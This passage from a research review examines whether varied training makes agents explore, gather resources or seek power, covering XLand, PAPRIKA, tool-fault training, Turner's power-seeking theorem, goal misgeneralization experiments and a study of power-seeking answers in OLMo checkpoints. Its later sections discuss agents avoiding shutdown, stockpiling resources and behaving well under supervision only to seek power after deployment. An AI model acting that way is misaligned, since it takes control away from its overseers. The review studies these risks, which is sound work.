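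| Choice of tasks | random, no-op filtering or prioritized replay | both selection methods did much better than random choice; replay did best, especially over many trials |
| Type of memory | recurrent, recurrent with attention, or transformer | the plain recurrent network failed to adapt; adding attention recovered most of the transformer's advantage |
| Length of memory | 600 to 4,200 steps | longer memory gave higher scores, especially over many trials |
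| Trials per training episode | up to 6 or up to 24 | agents trained on up to 6 stopped improving after 13; with up to 24 and a longer memory, they kept improving for over 30 minutes |

The pool-size comparison is the most relevant to varied training. The team trained two sizes of network on each pool for 25 billion steps, with the same curriculum, memory and teacher. The smaller pool combined 4,000 worlds with 50,000 games, and the larger one combined 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games. No agent could have practised more than a small part of its pool. The system ran each selected task for 30 episodes, so 25 billion steps would cover only about 1.3 million tasks if trials were of average length. The main difference was therefore how often games and worlds recurred. An agent would see each game about 25 times with the smaller pool, but only two or three times with the larger one.

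The team suspects that large networks overfit to the smaller pool, which fits this calculation. But 50,000 games is still varied training, and both agents started by imitating a teacher that had practised on the smaller pool. More variety therefore improved adaptation when there was already a lot. An agent trained on 50 games might explore as much but find fewer solutions, or it might not explore at all.

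The complexity comparison is weaker because the empty-room agents imitated a different teacher, which came from more than six generations of agents going back to the original XLand. The team also tested each group on its own kind of world. The researchers say they can't separate the effect of complexity from the effect of the teacher.

The curriculum results show that task variety alone is not enough for good adaptation. Choosing tasks at random gave the agent the most variety but produced the worst adaptation of the three methods. Prioritized replay adapted better, even though it trained on an archive of only 1,000 tasks at a time.

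The number of trials per training episode also matters, independently of how varied the tasks are. Agents that trained on up to 24 trials per episode adapted better even without a longer memory. Extending the memory to 7,200 steps did not help agents that trained on at most six, because their episodes never exceeded 1,800 steps. An agent learns to use early information only if training includes later trials in which that information is useful.

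### Language models that practise finding things out

A language model can explore by asking a question, making a guess or choosing an option, and the reply becomes part of the conversation, which serves as its memory. In *Training a Generally Curious Agent*, Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested whether practising many information-gathering games would help a model with games it had not practised. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and ten groups of tasks, including twenty questions, Wordle, Mastermind, Battleship, Minesweeper and a murder mystery.

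The training method, called PAPRIKA, has three steps:

1. The model plays each training task 20 times, or 100 times for Mastermind, with enough randomness to produce different strategies.
2. Training makes the model more likely to repeat its own successful games, of which there were 17,181.
3. For each task, training pairs the quickest success with a randomly chosen worse game and makes the model favour the quicker one. There were 5,260 such pairs.

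The model gets no credit for asking questions as such. It gets credit for winning quickly, so the training also discourages unnecessary questions.

A model trained on all ten groups succeeded more often than the original model on new tasks from every group, with an average relative improvement of 47%. In one game of yes-or-no questions, it identified an orca on its ninth question, even though it asked whether the animal was a shark after learning it was a mammal. The original model failed in all four of its attempts, and in one it asked whether the animal was human after learning that it lived in water.

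To test whether these skills carried over to new kinds of task, the researchers trained on nine groups of tasks and tested on the tenth. In one test, a bandit task with buttons in place of slot machines, the model had 20 presses before it had to name the button that gave a reward most often. Training on the other nine groups raised the success rate from 42.25% to 62.25%. This kind of training also helped on Wordle with longer and shorter words, but it hardly helped on Mastermind when that group was left out. On a standard bandit test, the improvement shrank as the number of buttons grew.

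The trained model still does worse than a very simple experiment. In the researchers' five-button example, pressing each button four times and naming the one that gave a reward most often would be right about 76% of the time. Better exploration may also not account for all of the improvement from 42% to 62%. The model fails the bandit task if it formats any of its 21 answers incorrectly, so a model that makes a formatting error on 2% of turns would lose about a third of its games. Several of the other task groups require the same format, so practising them could improve the success rate without making the model better at choosing buttons.

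As a control, Tajwar and colleagues trained the same model on 100,000 ordinary conversations between people and GPT-4. It got worse on all the task groups, so practice with long conversations does not explain PAPRIKA's improvement. But the conversations differ from the games in source and purpose as well as variety, and the researchers suspect that the model may have collapsed. They did not compare PAPRIKA with a model trained on the same number of games from a single group. Twenty questions accounted for 6,257 of the 17,181 successful games, so it could have supplied many of them.

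### Learning from repeated attempts

Language models can also train on several attempts at the same task, as AdA did. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) describes LaMer, a method that trains a model to maximize its reward over several attempts and has it reflect on feedback after one attempt and before the next. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, LaMer improved performance by 11% on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, 14% on Minesweeper and 19% on a simulated shopping site. It also did better on harder and unfamiliar tasks.

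The comparison changes the training objective and adds reflection, so it can't show how much each contributes. It also doesn't test the effect of varied tasks, but its result agrees with DeepMind's finding that agents adapt better when training gives them more trials. *MAGE* (2026) extends this kind of training to games against other players, where the hidden parameter is the opponent's strategy. The model trains against a varied population of opponents so that it learns to find and exploit their weaknesses.

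*Witness* (2026) trained models on fixed levels of interactive puzzle games, and they improved on new levels with the same rules. In the game with the largest improvement, the model completed an average of 0.75 new levels before training, and one trained version completed 5.94. The paper infers from these gains that training needs varied rules but not varied levels, though it did not test a model trained on varied levels. DeepMind's larger pool had more worlds as well as more games, so its results can't separate the effects of the two.

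Narrow training carries over less well to new games. In *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (2025), an agent trained on small, one-box Sokoban puzzles did better on larger, two-box puzzles than a baseline trained directly on those puzzles. But training on Sokoban transferred poorly to FrozenLake, where the player crosses a grid of ice without falling into holes.

*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) found that the type of training environment also matters. Language-model agents kept more of their ability in other settings when they were trained in environments that had more information to read and required more planning. Those trained in ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, kept the least. The number of tasks is therefore an incomplete measure of how varied the training is.

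Current agents still have trouble with hidden rules. *Learn2Play Bench* (October 2026) tests them on new text games with counterintuitive rules, such as one in which a worker gets promoted by stealing a colleague's lunch rather than by working hard. The best human players scored higher than any of the agents, tried more varied sequences of actions and recovered more often after setbacks. The agents could discover rules but had trouble building a strategy around them. Some also learned more slowly when the characters, objects or layout changed between episodes, even though the rules stayed the same.

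### Training on faulty tools

Language-model agents that use software tools face another kind of uncertainty. Users make typing errors, two tools can have the same name, and a working service can stop responding. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, applied domain randomization to these problems. (This is not the team that trained robot arms to test an object before striking it.) They took 199 tool-use tasks from existing benchmarks and altered them in 22 ways, which fall into four groups:

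- changes to the text, such as typing errors and reworded descriptions
- extra tools that duplicate or resemble the correct one
- misleading descriptions, names and response times
- errors while the tool is running, such as a timeout or a failed login

The researchers used the first three groups in training but left out runtime errors to test whether the training carried over to them. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model with 3 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning on 3,905 altered examples, rewarding it for calling the correct tool with the correct inputs. They compared it with an existing model trained by the same method on about 4,000 unaltered examples.

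| Accuracy on | Before reinforcement learning | Trained on clean examples | Trained on altered examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered tasks | 60.8% | 63.8% | 64.3% |
| Changed text | 59.4% | 61.8% | 63.4% |
| Extra tools | 41.3% | 49.5% | 49.6% |
| Misleading information | 16.2% | 18.8% | 31.2% |
| Runtime errors (never in training) | 37.1% | 32.3% | 41.2% |

Training on altered examples made the model more robust to misleading information and to runtime errors. Zhou and colleagues reported that the improvement on runtime errors, measured against the model trained on clean examples, closed about 27% of the gap between clean and faulty conditions. But clean training had made the model worse at handling runtime errors. The improvement is 9 percentage points over the clean-trained model and 4 over the model before any reinforcement learning.

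Training without misleading examples also improved accuracy on misleading information, but only from 18.8% to 23.0%. When misleading examples made up part of a training set of the same size, accuracy reached 30.3%, so most of the improvement came from practice with that kind of fault.

After runtime errors, the model trained on clean examples failed in 808 cases, giving up without calling a tool again in 380 and making a wrong call in 428. The model trained on altered examples failed in 702, giving up in about 240 and making a wrong call in about 462. It gave up about 140 fewer times, which produced about 106 more successes and 34 more wrong calls. Zhou and colleagues describe this as a more persistent retry policy.

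Persistence is different from checking, such as querying whether a service is available, looking up why a login failed, or comparing two similar tools before relying on either. The training examples did not reward checking, because each one contained all the information the model needed and called for an immediate tool call. The benchmark doesn't measure it either, since it gives full credit for calling the correct tool again after any error, even a failed login, which retrying would rarely fix in practice. The training therefore produced some robustness, but there is no evidence that it taught the model to check.

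The comparison is well controlled because the models had the same starting model and training method, and nearly the same amount of data. However, each model appears to have been trained only once, and the reported uncertainty covers the choice of test tasks but not random variation between training runs. A third model, trained on roughly equal numbers of clean and altered examples, did about as well on runtime errors as the one trained only on altered examples. Zhou and colleagues say that more altered examples lead to smaller losses, but their results clearly support this only for misleading information.

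### Which studies isolate the effect of variety

Two of these studies, DeepMind's comparison of task pools and the experiment with faulty tools, compare more varied with less varied training while holding nearly everything else equal. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes a similar comparison for software engineering, between an agent trained on tasks from one code library, getmoto, and one trained on tasks from five. It concludes that training transfers across diverse tasks.

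| Comparison | Less varied training | More varied training | Is everything else equal? | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdA, size of task pool | 50,000 games, 4,000 worlds | 500,000 games, 50,000 worlds | yes | score after several trials |
| AdA, complexity | one empty room | 4,000 terrains | no, the teachers and test worlds differ | score after several trials |
| Software tasks | one library | five libraries | the design varies the mixture of tasks | success on software tasks |
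| Tajwar and colleagues | none | nine task groups | no, the comparison is with the untrained model | success on the tenth group |
| LaMer | the same tasks | the same tasks | no, the objective changes | success on games and shopping tasks |
| Zhou and colleagues | clean examples | altered examples | nearly, but with one training run each | accuracy and types of failure |

None of the comparisons that isolate training variety measures how often agents take test actions. Researchers could measure this with DeepMind's hand-written tasks, some of which come in pairs that differ only in whether the agent can see the rules. In Irreversible Production, for example, several rules lead to dead ends, and one version of the task shows all the rules from the start. Researchers could train one agent on 50 games and another on 500,000, then count how many unnecessary rules each triggers in both versions.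 If varied training teaches agents to experiment, the agent trained on 500,000 games should experiment more when the rules are hidden, and neither agent should experiment when the rules are visible.

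## Whether these results show selection for general-purpose means

Varied training has produced agents that tolerate unknown conditions, infer hidden parameters and sometimes experiment. It would be a much larger result if varied training also selected for general-purpose means, so that agents learned to collect tools and resources and keep their options open whatever their task.

### The argument in four steps

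The reasoning behind the larger claim runs as follows:

1. Variety makes specialized solutions unprofitable.
2. What pays instead is whatever many tasks have in common.
3. Training finds it.
4. The agent keeps doing it in new settings.

The puck experiment supports step 1, since the policy trained without randomization did much worse than the one trained with it once the physics varied. The step is weaker for agents that can tell which case they are in. Variety rules out one fixed solution, but a single network can still hold many specialized ones. For example, a policy with memory can work out that the table is slippery and then push the way a policy trained only on slippery tables would, and a policy that sees its goal can take a route that suits only that goal.

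Step 2 is the most doubtful, because the tasks may have a skill in common rather than a general-purpose means. Every block-turning episode requires a secure grip, and every XLand game requires recognizing when the goal is met. Information about friction is a means, but knowing one table's friction doesn't help on the next. Collecting resources would help across many tasks only if the tasks supplied resources and let the agent use them later.

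The evidence for step 3 is mixed. Mikulik and colleagues' networks learned to experiment nearly optimally on small bandit problems, and DeepMind's Adaptive Agent learned to explore to find hidden rules. But when Zhou, Pinto and Gupta rewarded a robot's test movements only for later success at the task, the robot did not learn useful tests.

The Adaptive Agent also supports step 4, since it explored in hand-written tasks that it had never trained on. Behavior that carries over to new tasks isn't always helpful, though. The XLand agents that Stooke and colleagues trained walked into chasms and got stuck, because nothing in their training worlds could trap them.

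### When keeping options open pays

Suppose a reward of 10 lies in one of $n$ rooms off a hall, and the room changes at random from episode to episode. If the agent enters a wrong room, it gets nothing and can't go back. It can also wait in the hall, which subtracts 1 from its reward, in case a sign lights up over the right door.

| When the sign lights up | Enter a room at once | Wait in the hall first | Better choice |
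|---|---|---|---|
| Before the agent chooses | 10 | 9 | enter at once |
| Only after the agent has chosen to enter or wait | $10/n$ | 9 | wait |
| Never | $10/n$ | $10/n-1$ | enter at once |

The goals are equally varied in every row, and only the timing of the sign differs, so variety across episodes is not enough to make keeping options open worthwhile. The agent also has to be uncertain within the episode and expect to resolve that uncertainty while it can still act. Some variety is still necessary, because an agent whose reward was always in the third room would learn to walk straight there. If the rooms are not equally likely, waiting for a late sign is better as long as the most likely room holds the reward less than 90% of the time.

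The same reasoning applies to tools. Suppose the rooms are locked and the agent can carry one key from the hall. Taking a key to one room lowers its reward by 0.5, and taking a master key lowers it by 1. An agent that already knows its goal takes the ordinary key and earns 9.5. If it has to pick a key before learning its goal, it earns 9 with the master key and at most 4.5 on average with an ordinary key, even with only two rooms. The master key is a general-purpose means, and varied goals make it worth taking only when the agent has to choose before learning its goal.

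Training can still leave an agent with a habit of waiting even when waiting doesn't help. If the sign is lit from the start in one episode out of ten and lights up late in the rest, the best policy averages 9.1, while a policy that always waits averages 9. Because the difference is about 1%, training does little to remove the unnecessary waiting, and an observer could mistake it for a general preference for keeping options open.

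Most of the agents in these studies saw their goal from the start. The main exception is OpenAI's robot hand, which got its targets one at a time. But its success counts can't show whether it stayed prepared for different possible next targets.

### The power-seeking theorem

The formal case that many goals call for the same means comes largely from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They define the power of a state as the average, over many possible reward functions $R$, of how well an agent could do from there:

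$$\mathrm{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V_R^{*}(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

Here $V_R^{*}(s,\gamma)$ is the highest total reward available from state $s$, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent can't control the reward for its current state. Suppose every state has a random reward between 0 and 1. An agent in a shutdown state stays there forever and gets one draw, which averages 1/2. An agent that can settle in either of two states gets the better of two draws, which averages 2/3, so its current state has more power.

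According to the theorem, most reward functions favour keeping options open. A small case shows why. Suppose a left door leads to one place where the agent can stay, a right door leads to two, and only the long-run average reward matters. If the rewards 1, 2 and 3 are assigned to the three places in every possible order, the best place is on the left in two of the six orders and on the right in four. More generally, swapping the left place's reward with that of one particular place on the right turns any assignment that favours the left door into one that favours the right, so assignments that favour the right must be at least as numerous.

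Shutdown is a single state that the agent can't leave, so by the same counting, most reward assignments make it best to avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with Pac-Man, where being caught by a ghost leads to one "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of long-run outcomes within reach.

The theorem describes the best policy for each goal separately, whereas randomized training produces one policy for all the goals. How closely that policy matches the best policy for each goal depends, as with the rooms, on when the agent learns which goal it has. Let $s_0$ be the starting state and $s_k$ the state after $k$ steps, and suppose the agent receives no reward before it learns its goal.

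| When the agent learns $R$ | Quantity that training maximizes | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | $\mathbb{E}_R\big[\max_\pi V_R^{\pi}(s_0)\big]$ | the best route for each goal |
| After $k$ steps | $\mathbb{E}_R\big[V_R^{*}(s_k)\big]$, by choice of the first $k$ actions | a position that suits many goals |
| Never, and it sees no rewards | $\max_\pi \mathbb{E}_R\big[V_R^{\pi}(s_0)\big]$ | the best route for the average goal |

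The quantity in the middle row is the average used in the definition of power. If states are equally rewarding on average, an agent that learns its goal late does best by moving to the most powerful state it can reach. In that case, randomized training directly rewards power-seeking in Turner's sense.

An agent that sees its goal at the start behaves differently. In the two-door example, it goes right in four cases out of six because its highest reward is there, and left in the other two. It chooses the side with more options more often, but gains nothing from the options it doesn't use. If the agent never learns its goal and every place is equally rewarding on average, it has no reason to prefer either door.

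The theorem also covers only optimal policies in finite environments that the agent observes fully. It counts every assignment of rewards equally, though Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to choose good ones. In one of their examples, moving to a more powerful state is a detour for most reward functions. They only conjecture, in the discussion section, that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, and they say they do not yet understand formally when power-seeking disempowers other agents. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that the result supports the claim that agents tend to avoid shutdown, but would support fears of catastrophe only if agents saw disempowering humanity as necessary to prevent shutdown.

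Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, later relaxed the assumption that agents are optimal, requiring only that changing their objective can change what they choose. A policy that takes its goal as an input plausibly meets this mild condition. But the conclusion is still about most objectives, taken one at a time. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) also defines a convergent instrumental goal by what an agent with a randomly chosen final goal would probably pick. It assumes that the agent expects its goals to stay the same, whereas a task-randomized agent gets a new goal every episode.

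### Goals that training leaves undetermined

Trained agents don't receive random goals, so a theorem about most goals may not describe them. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) address this by assuming that an agent learns some goal that fits its training, though perhaps not the intended one. Many goals can fit the same training. For example, if a game's coin always lies at the end of the level, both "get the coin" and "reach the end" explain the agent's behaviour.

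They then put the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. In this situation it can no longer reach any state it saw in training, so training says nothing about the rewards ahead. The proof works by swapping rewards:

1. Suppose the learned goal makes shutdown the best choice. Shutdown pays its reward only once, so that reward must be larger than the reward of any state the agent could visit repeatedly.
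2. Swap the reward for shutdown with the reward of one such repeatable state. The swap changes nothing about training, so the new goal fits the training just as well.
3. Under the new goal, the agent can collect the larger reward again and again, so it avoids shutdown.
4. With $n$ repeatable states, every goal that favours shutdown has $n$ counterparts that avoid it.

At least $n/(n+1)$ of the goals that fit the training therefore lead the agent to avoid shutdown, which is half when $n=1$ and 90% when $n=9$. Krakovna and Kramar did not train any agents. They assume, among other things, that the agent learns a goal, that training picks this goal at random from those that fit, and that later rewards count almost as much as immediate ones.

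In this argument, the agent avoids shutdown because training left its goals undetermined, even if training never rewarded staying active. More varied training can weaken the argument, because it visits more states and rules out more goals. The proof also assumes a single learned goal, which doesn't fit a policy that receives a new goal as input in each episode.

### Keys and chests

It is easier to test directly whether an agent keeps pursuing a learned means after it stops being useful. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent in randomly generated mazes containing keys and chests. The agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests.

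In the test mazes, the agent routinely delayed its reward by going out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, though only half the keys were useful. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the pictures of keys it already held, which were displayed in a corner of the screen. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the agent had learned to gather as many keys as possible and sometimes visit a chest.

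Their result is good evidence that an agent can keep pursuing a means after it stops being useful, even when its reward was correct throughout training. It is weaker evidence about how common this is, because they report a lower average return in the test mazes but don't count surplus keys. The agent also had the same task in every maze, and keys were a means to only one end. The experiment therefore bears on step 4 of the argument but leaves open whether training on varied goals selects for means useful to all of them.

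The agent had no reason to learn when to stop collecting keys in the training mazes. With 5 keys and 10 chests, for instance, every key opens a chest, so collecting all the keys is always a good strategy. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) rebuilds the task and makes this point explicit. In most levels with 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent that values keys for their own sake behaves almost like one that values only chests, but in most levels with 10 keys and 3 chests, it makes long detours that reveal it values the keys themselves.

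Collecting surplus keys would not always be a mistake, because an agent that didn't know how many chests lay ahead would have good reason to carry spares, just as the agent in the hall had reason to buy the master key. Researchers could distinguish hedging from a leftover habit by showing the agent all the chests in some levels and hiding them in others. An agent that was hedging would gather fewer spares when it could see the chests.

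A flawed reward can lead to similar behavior. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge that climbed a ladder on the way to a key and then stayed at the top indefinitely. The agent was trained on a learned reward function, one estimated by a network, that rewarded it for reaching the top of the ladder. The key collector, by contrast, learned the wrong rule from a correct reward.

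### Moving the coin

Langosco and colleagues also measured how variety in training affects such mistakes. In CoinRun, a side-scrolling game, the agent starts on the left and is rewarded only for reaching a coin. They trained it with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level and tested it with the coin in random places. The agent ran skilfully to the end and generally ignored the coin.

They then trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Randomizing just 2% of levels greatly reduced the mistake, and randomizing more reduced it further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicates the original failure and finds that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to find coins anywhere in the level.

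What varied mattered more than how much variety there was. The CoinRun agents trained on 100,000 randomly generated levels, with different obstacles and enemies, and still learned the wrong goal because the coin was always at the end wall. The amount of relevant variety an agent needs also depends on the task. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a piece of cheese in a maze, and varied the cheese's position within a region of the upper right corner. The agent still relied on location until that region was quite large.

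These results count against the simplest version of the selection argument. When training includes cases where a means doesn't serve the goal, the agent learns to drop the means in those cases. If some training mazes had contained too many keys, collecting every key would have reduced the agent's reward, and it might have learned to stop once it had enough. Varied training should entrench a means only when it stays useful across nearly all the variation, as a master key does when the agent is given its goal late.

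### Studies of agents that gather resources

A direct test would randomize what an agent must do and check whether this makes it store up resources. A brief search of preprints up to October 2026 found no study in which randomized demands alone had this effect, though a wider search might.

The closest study is *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which rewards agents for *empowerment*, a measure of how many distinguishable outcomes an agent can bring about from where it is. An agent that can reliably reach any of eight rooms from a hall has three bits of empowerment, and an agent locked in one room has none.

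The method divides each training episode in two. One policy acts first, then the system draws a random skill and a second policy carries it out from wherever the first one stopped. A classifier predicts the skill from what happened. The first policy earns a high reward for reaching states where the classifier can easily identify the skill, which are states where the agent can do many different things.

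In Craftax-Classic, a survival game of gathering, crafting and fighting, the agents collected wood and saplings, built a crafting table, made tools, and avoided and killed zombies. Without any reward from the game itself, they completed 7 or 8 of its 22 achievements after a billion steps, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier method of exploring without rewards. An agent rewarded only for surviving learned to survive but not to craft.

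The design closely resembles the late sign in the hall, since the first policy has to prepare before the system draws the skill. But Ji and colleagues rewarded empowerment directly and measured it over the agent's inventory, so collecting materials raised the reward almost by definition. The choice of what to measure also affected what the agent did in another of their tasks, where a simulated ant shared an arena with a ball. The ant went to the middle of the arena when empowerment covered every part of its state, and to the ball when empowerment covered only the ball's position.

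Researchers could run the missing test in the same game by rewarding an agent only for fulfilling a request, such as making a particular tool. One group would get the same request every time, another a random request at the start, and a third a random request after 500 steps. If the argument from the rooms is right, only the third group should stockpile materials before knowing what it needs. If the second group also stockpiled more than the first, variety would have a larger effect than the theory predicts.

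Tool use can also emerge without varied goals. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), simulated agents played hide-and-seek with no direct reward for touching objects. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders learned to use the available tools to modify their surroundings. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to use ramps to get over obstacles into the hiders' shelter. This sequence of strategies was fairly robust as long as training randomized the environment. However, the pressure to use tools came from the opponents, and the agents used the tools for only one game.

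### The case for extending the results

The best reason to expect resource-seeking is that information and resources play the same role in the theory. An action can increase later reward by improving the agent's belief, as a test does, or its state, as picking up a tool does. Agents have learned through ordinary training on reward to use better beliefs and sometimes to seek them, so they could learn to seek better states too.

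Agents often learn their goals late outside the laboratory too. An assistant that works through a series of jobs learns about the later ones only after starting the earlier ones. If it can reuse leftover money, accounts or computing power on the next job, it may benefit from gathering more than the current job needs. Training on long, varied sequences of such jobs would repeatedly recreate the conditions of the late sign.

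A habit can also spread without training rewarding it everywhere. Always waiting in the hall lost only 1% of the reward in the mixed example, and the key collector kept gathering keys after they stopped being useful.

Seeing no power-seeking in training may not be very reassuring either. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that policies with broad, misaligned goals would behave well as long as they expected supervisors to penalize misbehavior, and would seek power more openly after deployment. That argument applies only to agents that can recognize supervision and plan around it, and none of the robot or game studies described here tested for either ability.

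### The case against

The case against selection for general-purpose means is stronger for the agents in these studies. The simulator usually reset the world after each episode, or even each trial, so nothing they collected could serve a later goal. The experiments left out the conditions under which theory predicts resource-gathering, so their results can't show that varied training produces it.

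The agents also passed up some of the opportunities they had. XLand agents gained almost nothing from having spent a minute in a world before their goal changed, and there is no sign that the Adaptive Agent gave up early reward to learn more for later trials. These agents were good at using what they came across, which is easier to learn than giving up reward now for something useful later.

Developers can also train against unwanted acquisition. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) discusses the objection that training systems not to seek power in unintended ways may not be very hard if people actively try, since human evolution involved no such effort. It acknowledges the objection's force but still predicts that incentives towards power-seeking will show up, by default, in systems that plan strategically in pursuit of problematic objectives. The coin experiment shows that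 a little well-chosen variety in training can correct a mistaken goal, but only if designers know which mistake to look for.

Finally, *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) suggests that more training on reward doesn't steadily increase a language model's talk of power-seeking. The study tested 16 versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model, saved at successive stages of its training. Each version answered the same 76 prompts, on subjects such as evading shutdown, copying itself and deceiving people, and another model judged the answers. The share of answers with power-seeking reasoning was 25.0% after training on example answers and 38.2% after further training on preferences between answers. It reached 46.1% early in reinforcement learning and fell to 11.8% by the end. Between the version trained on example answers and the final version,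 13 prompts stopped producing such answers and 3 started. Chance alone would produce a split this uneven about one time in 50.

The height of the early peak is uncertain, because a second judge agreed with the first on only 55% of the answers at that stage. The prompts also measure what a model writes, which may differ from what it would do with real resources. All 16 versions came from a single training run, so Alparslan and colleagues can't tell whether more varied tasks would have raised or lowered the rate.
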